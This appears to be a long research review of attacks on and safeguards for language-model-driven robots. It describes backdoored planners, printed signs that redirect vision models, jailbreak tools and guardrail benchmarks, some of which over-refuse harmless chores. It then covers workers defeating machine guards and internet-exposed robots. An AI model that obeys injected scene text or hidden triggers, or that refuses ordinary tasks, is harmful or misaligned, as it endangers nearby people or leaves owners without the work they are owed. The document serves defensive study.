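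Finally, the team ran a backdoored planner on a real robot, a UR5e arm on a wheeled base. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. When somebody asked for an apple and added the trigger word, the robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and went through the motion of cutting the toy hand. This was a demonstration, and the team gives no success rate for the arm.

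Planting the backdoor takes a specialist with a supplier's access. Someone else with no expertise can then trigger it with one word, if they know the word and their requests reach the planner. The robot would also need a knife and a hand within reach. The models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Al Nahian and colleagues left testing a defence to future work.

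### Written signs that redirect a robot

Planners that use a camera can read text in a scene and sometimes mistake it for instructions. Someone can therefore mislead a robot without speaking to it or touching it, as with the printed notice in the earlier hospital example.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap attack that uses printed notes. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a model to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the right basket. Before each photograph, they laid one of 20 printed notes on the table, or a harmless greeting as a control. They used three table arrangements, three phrasings of the order and three models, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

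The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, in 5.0%. The harmless greeting never redirected any of them. Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels failed every time, while notes written as if they came from the operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator had stated one, so a more detailed order made the robot easier to mislead.

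In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan referred to the note. The models treated the note as an order that outranked the operator's. Qwen was less attentive to notes than the other models, but it was also better at refusing them. It mentioned the note and rejected it in about a fifth of the failed attacks against it, or some 345 trials, and mentioned and obeyed it in 90. Among trials where the explanation mentioned the note, Qwen therefore followed it about 21% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. The paper's own figures thus contradict the team's argument that Qwen resisted only because it tended not to notice notes, and that it obeyed whenever it did mention one.

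Simple defences worked well. Adding an instruction to ignore writing in the scene cut the success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o, 0.3% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. Asking the same model to review its plan in a separate conversation cut the rate to between 0% and 4.1%. Software that painted over all text in the image stopped every attack, but a robot that can't read would struggle to find a warehouse shelf or the right medicine bottle.

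In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited photographs of real streets and asked a driving model what to do. When told to drive ahead, the model turned right because of the text on an advertising billboard. When told to drive forward past a sign saying that the road was closed, it drove on. A rule to ignore all writing would prevent the first mistake, but the model would then always ignore road closure signs.

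No robot arm moved in the fruit experiment, and the worst outcome was an apple in the wrong basket. The paper's opening picture shows a note on a coffee cup that would make an arm reach towards a person, but this illustrates the danger and was not one of the tests. *CHAI* (2025), by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, mainly at the University of California, Santa Cruz, provides better evidence on signs that affect moving machines.

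Researchers found that a plain sign is often not enough to make a robot follow the sign's instruction. In one test, a driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians when somebody held up a sign telling it to go ahead, but it drove on when the same word was shown in different colours. The team therefore built a program that searches for the best combination of wording, colour, size and position, and for a sign that works across many images of a scene. In simulation, the best signs succeeded in 95.5% of attempts against a drone system that tracks objects, 81.8% against the driving system and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to land. Against a real robotic vehicle, the best success rate was at least 87%. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish.

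The team assumed that the attacker knows the robot's task and the instructions its maker gave the model, and can test signs on the model beforehand. Designing such a sign takes a specialist, but a non-specialist could put it up. The attacker could take it down afterwards, which would leave investigators little to find unless the robot had saved its camera images.

### How far the experiments got towards an injury

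| Experiment | Access | Expertise to repeat it | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again (Robey and colleagues) | At the machine | None | Jackal and Go2; Dolphins only wrote plans |
| RoboPAIR | At the machine | General technical skill | Same |
| BadRobot | At the machine, by voice | None, with the wording in hand | Two arms |
| Chatbot ratings (Azeem and colleagues) | Chatbot only | None | Nothing |
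| RoboJailBench | Model only | General technical skill | Nothing |
| MuTRAP | Supplier, then at the machine | Specialist to plant, none to set off | An arm with a toy knife |
| Notes on a table (Samarakoon and colleagues) | In the camera's view | None | Nothing |
| CHAI | In the camera's view | Specialist | A robotic vehicle |

None of the teams reports how much time or money its attack took. The simplest attacks required only a sentence or a sheet of paper, and a way to get near the robot.

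These studies count three kinds of result as a success. In some, a model agreed to a request. In others, it wrote a plan that would cause harm if a robot followed it. Only a few had a machine carry out the movement. No experiment put a person in danger, so it is unknown whether a person would have stepped aside. The success rates also don't distinguish between a robot dog walking into an adult's leg and one walking into a toddler at the top of a staircase.

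The results for moving robots and for recent models come from separate experiments. Robey's and Zhang's teams used models from 2023 and 2024 to drive their robots, while the 2026 benchmark tested newer models only on still images. On a real robot, a newer model might refuse more of the old requests. It might also be better at carrying out the ones it accepts, since some early attacks failed only because the model wrote code the robot could not run.

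The studies provide even less evidence about robots with certified safety functions. Dolphins is software, with no brakes to test. The Jackal's planner could not alter the conventional software that maps the room and steers. That software may well have stopped the robot before it reached a person, but the team does not report whether it did. The only safeguard outside the language model that any of these teams reports defeating was the Go2's obstacle avoidance, which was ordinary software that the assistant had permission to switch off.

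The experiments with the two Universal Robots arms come closest to testing certified limits, because both arms belong to a collaborative line with built-in limits on force and speed. But the Binghamton arm held a toy knife, and a force limit chosen for an empty gripper would offer little protection against a real knife. Neither team measured how hard its arm pushed or reported whether the safety functions ever activated.

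## Tests of safeguards for language-driven robots

Most of the attacks described so far only had to get past a model's own refusals. Since 2025, researchers have built several programs that check a robot's plans, and these block most jailbreaks in their developers' tests. Independent tests are less encouraging. In the largest comparison, the program that stopped the most attacks also refused most of the harmless tasks.

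### Why chatbot filters suit robots badly

A chatbot filter checks the words of a request or an answer for harm, so it misses orders such as "walk forward", which are harmful only if someone is in the way.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The program, Blindfold, runs a small language model on the attacker's computer. It breaks a harmful goal into ordinary movements, checks that a robot could perform them in that order, and adds irrelevant actions to disguise the purpose. The team tested it on a simulated household robot whose planner, GPT-4o, had an added safety prompt. With one attempt per request, 93% of the harmful requests got through. Adding Llama Guard, Meta's filter for chatbots, lowered this only to 86%. A tool that compares the model's output with formal safety rules lowered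 it to 77%.

Building Blindfold took specialists, but asking again in plain movements, as in the RoboPAIR study, is a cruder version of the same trick.

### Judging each action against earlier ones

Some of the Binghamton University researchers who hid a trigger word in a robot's planner have also designed a defence, described in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). It checks a robot's plan for harm that no single action reveals. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put somebody's medicine in it a few steps earlier.

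PROTEA first removes from the description of the room every object that the plan does not involve. A language model acting as judge then checks the planned actions one at a time, using the current state of the remaining objects and a list of the earlier actions to decide whether each action is malicious. If it finds an action malicious, the plan stops. Otherwise, a second call to a language model predicts how the action would change the room, and the judge uses the updated description for the next action. By the time the robot is due to throw the box away, the description should show that the medicine is inside.

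To test this, the team took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviours into copies of them. It wrote 91 behaviours in six categories, including fires, electrical hazards, poisoning, harm to pets and the loss of important belongings. In the easy cases, the harmful actions came together at the start or end of the plan, while in the hard cases at least five harmless steps separated them. None of the categories covers hitting or cutting a person, so the test provides little evidence about direct violence.

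The team compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan at once. The table gives the results for three of the six judge models.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
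| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these models, judging step by step caught no more harm and raised more false alarms. The judges flagged actions that were only wasteful or redundant, such as throwing out clean towels. Step-by-step judging helped the other three models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of the harmful plans when they saw the whole plan. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, called PROTEA "reasonably accurate" in Popular Science, which is fair if the buyer picks a suitable model.

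The share of correct alarms would be much lower in a home, because nearly all of a household robot's plans are harmless. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. It would raise about 51 alarms per thousand plans, and only one would be correct. An owner who gets that many false alarms may well switch the check off.

The team also had a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base, carry out one of the harmful plans by dropping a medicine container in the bin. This showed the plan was practical, but the team does not report a trial in which PROTEA stopped the robot. It also did not test attackers who could revise a plan after seeing the judge's verdict.

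### Turning general rules into rules for the scene

RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), deals more directly with the problem of walking forward. It starts with a few general rules that the robot's designer writes in advance, which in the paper's tests were to respect privacy, not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model uses these rules and the robot's current map of places, objects and people to write specific rules for that scene, such as a ban on driving to the spot where a person is standing. This model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak cannot directly influence it.

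The language model writes the specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating which events may happen and in what order. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against these rules and replaces it if it breaks one. This last step has been proven to always enforce the rules, but the proof does not cover whether the language model wrote the right ones.

In one trial of a safeguard called RoboGuard, researchers told a wheeled robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because the map contained no people. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a rule that stopped the robot from driving into them.

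The main test used 70 harmful prompts, ten wordings of each of seven tasks from the RoboPAIR study, in three kinds of simulated surroundings. The RoboPAIR attack succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. The researchers then let the attack program revise its prompts against the guarded robot. The success rate was 2.5% when the program had access only to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs, and 5.2% when it also had access to RoboGuard's internal rules and the robot's map. A person talking to a household robot would not normally have that access, though someone with general technical skill might get it by running a copy of the software. Each of these attacks took 15 calls to a language model, which cost very little.

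RoboGuard was also tested on a real Jackal, the small wheeled robot from the earlier jailbreak experiments. RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when the robot was unguarded and with none when RoboGuard was running. However, the attacks on the real robot were prepared in advance and did not adapt to the defence. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks, but ten is too few to measure the rate of false alarms reliably. A safeguard that wrongly refused a quarter of harmless tasks would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

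Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. If the robot's sensors miss a person, or an attacker deceives the sensors, RoboGuard may have no rule to protect that person.

In October 2026, an independent team retested RoboGuard. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues found that 4 of the 70 harmful prompts got through, and 7 when the attack program could see RoboGuard's reasoning and adapt. SafePlan, which screens the request and then verifies the plan, let through 2 prompts, and 6 when the attack could adapt. These numbers are small, but both defences did worse against the adaptive attack.

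In the retest, every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard passed because the language model had written a bad rule. In one case, the harmful part of the request was to leave an oven running with its door open. The model wrote a rule that forbade switching the oven off, and the program enforced it.

Taheri and colleagues also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hid one harmful step among ordinary chores. RoboGuard allowed the harm in 9% of them and SafePlan in 5%. Each handled fewer than 20% of the instructions correctly, because they usually rejected the whole request, including its harmless parts. The team's own system, RuleGraph, splits a request into parts, drops the harmful ones and checks a plan for the rest against each rule. The model that judges the plan never sees the planner's explanation, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect its verdict. RuleGraph blocked every attack, including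 the adaptive ones, handled 84% of the mixed instructions correctly, and completed all 40 entirely harmless instructions. But its developers wrote the mixed test and did not use a physical robot, so these results need independent testing, as RoboGuard's did.

### Six guardrails on the same tasks

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six guardrails on one simulated household robot in October 2026, because defences are hard to compare when each team uses its own test. "Guardrail" here covers both plan checks and filters that read a request before planning starts. The robot received 300 harmless instructions and 300 harmful ones, with each harmful instruction reworked by five kinds of attack: RoboPAIR, the three BadRobot methods (role-play, mismatch and rewording), and POEX, which adds a short string of text that a program has found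 to weaken refusals.

The team ran every test with two planners, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how often attacks caused the intended harm in the simulator, averaged over the five attacks, and how often each guardrail refused harmless tasks. For guardrails with several versions, the figures are for the one that reads only the text of the request.

| Guardrail | What it reviews | Harm done, GPT-4o | Harm done, DeepSeek | Harmless tasks refused, DeepSeek |
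|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | 41.9% | |
| Llama Guard | Request | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | Request | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Request | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Whole plan | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

Every guardrail helped, but most left an attacker with at least a third of the original chance of success. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe was by far the best at preventing harm, but it also refused 91% of the harmless tasks. The robot finished only 11% of its ordinary work, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

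The most harmful attack differed by guardrail. With GPT-4o as planner, it was POEX against Llama Guard (33%), RoboPAIR against EMBGuard (35%) and role-play against AgentSpec (42%). Rewording got past Llama Guard 67% of the time but led to harm only 25% of the time, and it was the least harmful attack on the unguarded robot. This fits the RoboJailBench results, which suggested that rewording often removes some of the harm.

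Llama Guard, a chatbot filter, is also poorly suited to checking a robot's plans. With GPT-4o, it refused 2.7% of harmless tasks when it read the request but 21.7% when it read the planned actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan sound riskier out of context. Harm often depends on the scene, but giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard a camera image made them refuse less and also miss more attacks. The share of attacks that got past EMBGuard's review of the request, for instance, rose from 33% to 64%.

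The result for RoboGuard is hard to interpret. It did not intervene in 93% of the attacks on DeepSeek, yet the rate of harm fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its ability to make the robot plan again, but a guardrail that intervened in 7% of attacks cannot have prevented harm in 18% of them, so something else in the set-up must have changed the outcome. RoboGuard did much better in its developers' tests, which may be partly because those tasks suited a robot that mostly drives around, whereas the benchmark includes fires, poisoning and electric shocks.

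These figures probably overstate how well the guardrails work, because neither attack was tuned to get past them. RoboPAIR refined its prompts against the planner, and POEX developed its text on a separate model.

### Newer models and a check at every stage

The planners in these tests were old, but newer ones still need checks. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a real robot arm. Harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Most of the tasks test judgement in ordinary work and involve no attacker. In one, the user asks the robot to put a pan on a board and then hand it over, although the pan is being heated.

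The team's defence, LEASH, has three gates. The first reviews the request and the camera images, the second reviews each action, and the third reviews operations that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, was too slow for these checks. It took about 20 seconds per review, and a task needed at least ten reviews, so the team switched to a faster type of model that only scores options. LEASH reduced harm for all six planners and eliminated it for four of them on the real arm, while largely preserving their ability to finish tasks. The result is promising, but the test had only 13 tasks, and because they were fixed, no attacker could rewrite a request after a refusal.

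Some models also became overly cautious when people were near the real arm, although they had worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. Simulated tests may therefore underestimate how often a robot will refuse harmless tasks near people.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

A certified force or speed limit still holds after a jailbreak and doesn't block harmless chores by misclassifying them as crimes, though it may make the robot slower or weaker. But many harmful acts are slow and gentle enough to stay within such limits, like pouring boiling water in Barez's example. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out that an arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. Likewise, separate collision detection can stop an arm that hits someone but not one that hands them a hot pan.

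Huang, Yang and colleagues tested Blindfold on a real UFactory arm with its built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles switched on. They tried each of 20 harmful requests once. Eighteen got past the safety prompt, and the arm carried out 12. A toy stood in for a person, and in one trial the arm moved to the toy and clipped its hair with the gripper. The team concludes that conventional limits do little to prevent dangerous behaviour. They do little to stop the act itself, but they are mainly meant to make any injury less severe, and the team does not report measuring the force on the toy. Half of the requests were about damaging objects or invading privacy, which speed limits are not meant to prevent.

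Another protection is to prevent the model from changing the safety settings. The Go2 robot dog's assistant could switch off obstacle avoidance because its software gave it a command to do so. If the maker removes the model's access to that command, a jailbreak cannot use it, and the robot keeps its ordinary abilities. None of these studies measures how much this helps. Removing the command would not stop an intruder who takes over the robot's computer.

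Google has published more than most developers about how it combines such layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before acting and call on separate low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a planning model that can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. The feature resembles the protective stop on a factory robot, but it depends on the model to detect the person and trigger the stop. Google DeepMind says that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

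In Google's own tests, reported in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), leading models had trouble keeping to the physical limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, the major models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each broke such limits at least 30% of the time when they also had to reason about physics and images. Those models are no longer the newest, and Parada reports that Google's 2026 model follows safety constraints better than its predecessors, though a test score does not establish a certified failure rate.

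Hardware makers are working on other safeguards. Popular Science reports that Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, is designing humanoids to fold in on themselves if a joint breaks, so that they do not topple onto someone. This would not stop a robot from following a harmful order. Nvidia is reportedly developing chips that interpret a humanoid's surroundings and stop it when conditions are unsafe. The chips could help against both falls and harmful orders, but they again rely on software to recognise the danger.

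For now, the terms of use make whoever builds or deploys the robot responsible. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the planning model, forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury.

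## Surveys of workplaces: disabled guards and exposed robots

Specialists developed most of the attacks described so far. A factory worker can often get past a safeguard more easily, because much of the protection around industrial machines, including caged robots, consists of fences, light barriers and doors with switches that stop the machine. Two German surveys estimate how often workers defeat such safeguards on machines in general. Most of the workers who did so wanted to do their jobs faster or more easily. The surveys are therefore good evidence of what people without security training can do, but not of how often anyone tries to hurt a colleague.

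### Two estimates that measure different things

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied metalworking firms for Germany's accident insurers. In 2004 they asked 940 people what share of machine safeguards workers had defeated. About 65% were insurers' inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other staff on training courses. The average estimate across all 940 was about 37%.

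The insurers' research institute ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022, this time in all industries. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines.

| | 2006 study | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
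| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Defeated temporarily | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Defeated permanently | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

In the same factory, the percentage of machines with a defeated safeguard can be very different from the percentage of safeguards defeated. If ten machines have four safeguards each and workers defeat one safeguard on three machines, that is 30% of the machines but only 7.5% of the safeguards. The drop from 37% to 27% therefore doesn't show how much has changed.

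The later survey's figure for wood and metal firms, 39.6% of machines, is the most comparable to the 2006 study. Estimates also depend on who is asked. In 2006, inspectors put the share of defeated safeguards at 38% and safety specialists put it at 32%, and the later survey relied mainly on safety professionals. When DGUV asked respondents to compare the situation with ten years earlier, 57.3% thought that workers defeated safeguards on fewer machines, and 18.5% thought they did so on more.

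In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as a door with a switch. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9% for protective devices, such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV says the last figure is lowest because people generally find these devices less of a hindrance.

### Why workers do it

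Workers usually defeat a safeguard because it slows down a task or makes it impossible. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks where workers do this most often, 52.1% named setting up and adjusting the machine, and 51.1% named repairs. These jobs often require watching the machine closely while it moves.

Apfeld and colleagues describe a computer-controlled milling machine that a firm used to finish large moulds. The operator had to steer the cutter by hand to its starting point inside a hollow part of the mould, but could not see well enough through the door's window. The cutter would break on contact below 5,000 revolutions a minute, and the machine's set-up mode allowed only 50. Someone had therefore permanently disabled the door switch so that the machine could run at full speed with the door open.

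This machine was one of many with defeated safeguards. The team's inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire on each of 202 such machines, which they had found themselves or staff had pointed out. Workers had defeated the safeguards on 100 of the machines for automatic operation, and 60 of these offered no safe way to do the necessary manual work. More than half of the machines whose age the inspectors recorded dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main cause.

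Employers and manufacturers often go along with defeating safeguards. In the later survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company, or in one they supervised, and only 16.9% could firmly rule it out. The question covered any past case, so the result does not show that half of all firms routinely tolerate defeated safeguards. The survey also found that 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own employees defeat safeguards, usually while installing or testing a machine. In the 2006 study, makers of door switches privately admitted that they sold far more of the matching part that fits into the switch than of the switches themselves.

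### How far to trust the estimates

Neither survey counted defeated safeguards. Apfeld and colleagues rejected a full inspection as too expensive, because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. Individual estimates also varied widely. In 2006, estimates for temporarily defeated safeguards averaged 22.7%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

DGUV found its respondents through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media advertisements. People who had seen the problem may have been more likely to answer, which would raise the estimate. But safety specialists miss cases that workers hide, and workers can often restore a safeguard before an inspection, which would lower the estimate. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

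The survey report also contains an error. According to the report, the 18.6% of respondents who found defeating acceptable or sometimes tolerable all came from firms with fewer than 50 employees, but only 14% of respondents worked in or for firms that small.

Where superiors tolerated workers defeating safeguards, respondents estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. These respondents were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by defeating (36.8% against 17.9%). These results are plausible but do not prove cause and effect, because the same person answered all the questions. Someone who knows their workplace well will probably know of more accidents, more defeated machines and more managers who looked away.

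The number of injuries is also uncertain. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year to the later survey, but the published results don't include it. The figure is probably an older estimate. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), a Canadian study, cites Apfeld for more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in Germany in 2008. The study also cites a Swiss survey of 300 companies, half of which had defeated protective devices.

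Very little of this evidence is about robots. Only 5 of the 202 machines in the 2006 study were robot systems, while 51 were machining centres like the one that finished moulds. The firms may have had few robots, so the low count doesn't show that workers leave robots' safeguards alone. A robot's cage often has the same kind of door switch as a machine tool, and someone programming a robot arm also needs to see exactly where the tool touches the workpiece. The figures for doors and fences are therefore a reasonable guide to caged robots, but they are of little use for robots that work without a cage.

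### What an insider could do

An employee who wants to hurt someone can defeat a machine's safeguards with little effort. This takes access to the machine but no expertise in robots or security. In the 2006 study, defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, though some cases took up to three hours. In about three-quarters of cases, nobody had to make or buy a tool. Most workers interfered with a door switch or removed a fixed guard. Only 4 of the 126 methods the inspectors recorded involved changing software, which the team says takes a great deal of knowledge.

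An insider might not have to disable a safeguard, because workers may already have disabled one, such as a door switch, to save time. If the insider does disable one, a manager who notices will probably assume that somebody was in a hurry. About 90% of the disabled safeguards in the 2006 study could be restored quickly, so the insider might also be able to remove the evidence before anyone investigates.

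The victim may also underestimate the danger. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on average, while the machines' operators rated it at 2.53. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe at such a machine, and 5% did not know that its safeguards had been defeated. These people would probably walk into a robot's reach without checking that it could not start.

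The insider still has to start the robot moving at the right moment. An operator with a legitimate login could run the robot's normal program, but aiming the robot at a person would require more control over its path. The inspectors linked 27 accidents and 13 near misses to the 202 machines, though the disabled guards were not necessarily the only cause. These cases show that ordinary movements can hurt people once a guard is gone. They don't show that an attacker could hit a chosen person at a chosen moment, because an accident can happen at any time during years of work.

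The German figures may also be a poor guide to collaborative robots, which depend on limits set in software. The 2006 team found few software changes partly because programmable safety controllers were still new. The later survey did not ask about software, so neither survey shows how often workers loosen a collaborative robot's limits to make it work faster.

### What makes defeating harder

KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), written by Ralf Apfeld, recommends that designers remove the incentive to defeat a safeguard, make the safeguard hard to defeat, and have the machine detect when it has been defeated. Apfeld considers the first the most important. If a job is impossible without defeating the guard, workers will find a way around any lock. Removing the incentive on the milling machine would require a mode that lets the operator see the cutter and run it fast enough, with other protection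 in place.

Removing workers' incentive to defeat guards doesn't stop someone who wants to hurt a person. The low figure for light barriers doesn't show that they are hard to defeat, because workers leave them alone when they are not in the way. Better design could still help indirectly, because a defeated door switch would look suspicious in a factory where nobody needs to defeat one.

The other two measures work whatever the motive. Makers can fit switches that respond only to one coded counterpart, hide the switches, or fasten guards with screws that cannot be undone. Apfeld and colleagues point out that hidden or permanently fixed parts make production and maintenance harder, so firms resist them. A determined insider with time alone at the machine could probably still get past many of these protections, but not in a few minutes with ordinary tools.

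A machine's controller can detect a defeated guard by comparing the signals from its switch with what should be happening. For instance, after a worker opens a door, the switch should send a signal when the door closes again. If the signals do not make sense, the controller stops the machine. Apfeld and colleagues add that the operator must not have access to this part of the program. A collaborative robot's safety settings need the same protection, because someone who can change the limits could otherwise change the check as well.

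In the later survey, 72.4% of respondents named intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, among the best ways to prevent tampering. A clear commitment by management came second with 66.9%. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, an information sheet about the survey, calls superiors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat. That is good advice for preventing shortcuts, but it would not help if the insider were a superior.

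### Robots that outsiders can reach

An employee already has access to the robot, while an outsider has to find a way in. Some companies make this easy by connecting their robots to the internet. For their 2017 study of the ABB arm, Quarta and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 50 robotics experts and received 20 replies. Of the 18 who answered a question about internet access, 5 said their robot controllers were accessible from the internet. Only 8 of 17 considered a cyberattack on robots realistic.

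Even a random sample with so few answers would be consistent with anything from a tenth to half of all users. This sample was not random, and more than half of the respondents worked in universities. Quarta and colleagues acknowledge that statistically significant results would need a larger survey.

The paper's other headline figure is that 60% of participants had customised their robots' safety measures. The appendix describes these customised measures as added protection, such as sensors that track people, and treats them as a sign that users had become more careful. The figure therefore does not show that 60% of users had weakened their safeguards, though it could be read that way because the paper mentions it next to the 30% who found the default measures too limiting.

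The same team spent about two weeks looking for exposed robots with Shodan and ZoomEye, two search services that index devices on the internet. They searched for the greeting that well-known manufacturers' robots send when another computer contacts their file-transfer service. They found 28 entries: 9 each for Fanuc and Yaskawa, 5 for ABB, 4 for Kawasaki and 1 for Mitsubishi. The paper's text mentions only three distinct ABB controllers, so there may be slightly fewer than 28 robots. One of the ABB controllers let anyone in without a password. For ethical reasons the team did not connect to any of the robots, so it is unknown what an intruder could have made them do.

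The 28 robots found in the search are about one in 46,000 of the 1.3 million industrial robots that the paper expected factories to have by 2018. That share is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which more than a quarter of respondents reported having robots accessible from the internet. The difference may arise partly because the search covered one service on a few brands, and because some respondents may have meant a protected connection for maintenance. The team also found 1,044 maintenance routers made by eWON, the brand in which it had discovered a flaw, though many were probably attached to machines other than robots.

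Two scans in 2018 looked for robots running ROS, the free robot software used in the simulated production line described earlier. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) used fast scanning software to search every address in IPv4, the older and still common internet numbering system, in less than five minutes. They found a number of systems that gave anyone access to a robot's sensors and motors. With permission from a research group at an American university, they read images from its robot's sensors and moved the robot over the internet. ROS is mainly a research platform, so this weakness mostly affected laboratories, but *Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018) reports that a similar search also found an industrial robot for sorting rubbish.

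Newer counts cover industrial control equipment in general. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found about 134,000 exposed systems in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory found far more, 19.6 million devices and services at 1.77 million addresses in 2024. Their count includes many building controls, such as heating and ventilation, and adds up observations from a whole year. Neither count shows how many of the systems control robots.

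Exposed equipment can stay exposed for a long time because its owners are hard to warn. About 70% of the systems Censys found were on consumer or mobile networks, where public records name only the network operator. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) adds that the company running the equipment may never hear about the problem. In July 2026, attackers used exposed controllers at American water systems to lock out the operators.

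In a 2026 survey of industrial security staff by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, 44% named internet-accessible devices as a way attackers get into industrial networks, up from 33% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Portable media and equipment, such as USB sticks and engineers' laptops, were named by 24%, up from 15%.

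One in five survey respondents had encountered attempts to deceive site staff with faked voices or images. Staff in industrial plants often approve remote access by phone once they recognise the caller, so someone with a cloned voice might gain access without knowing anything about robots. What they could do next would depend on the robot and on their skills. The survey covered industrial sites in general, and the article gives no separate figures for robots.

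Scans for exposed addresses may also miss robots that people can reach through the manufacturer's systems. Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* reports that Andreas Makris, who helped find the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, gained access to more than 11,000 robotic lawnmowers through their maker's remote-access system.

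## Incidents and public demonstrations

In the spring of 2026, Makris drove one of the mowers he could reach onto a reporter who had agreed to lie in its way. This is one of the few public cases in which somebody steered a hijacked robot into a person. Other widely reported cases involve thousands of vacuum cleaners and a humanoid with a BB gun. The cases differ greatly in what they prove. The 2024 hijackings of Ecovacs vacuums are the only ones in which strangers clearly meant to upset the robots' owners.

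### The humanoid and the BB gun

In December 2025, the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which its presenter, Jason Howell, tried to get a humanoid robot to shoot him with a BB gun. OpenAI's ChatGPT supplied the robot's replies and instructions. According to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*, the robot appears to have been a Unitree G1, given a voice and personality as Howell's "AI best friend".

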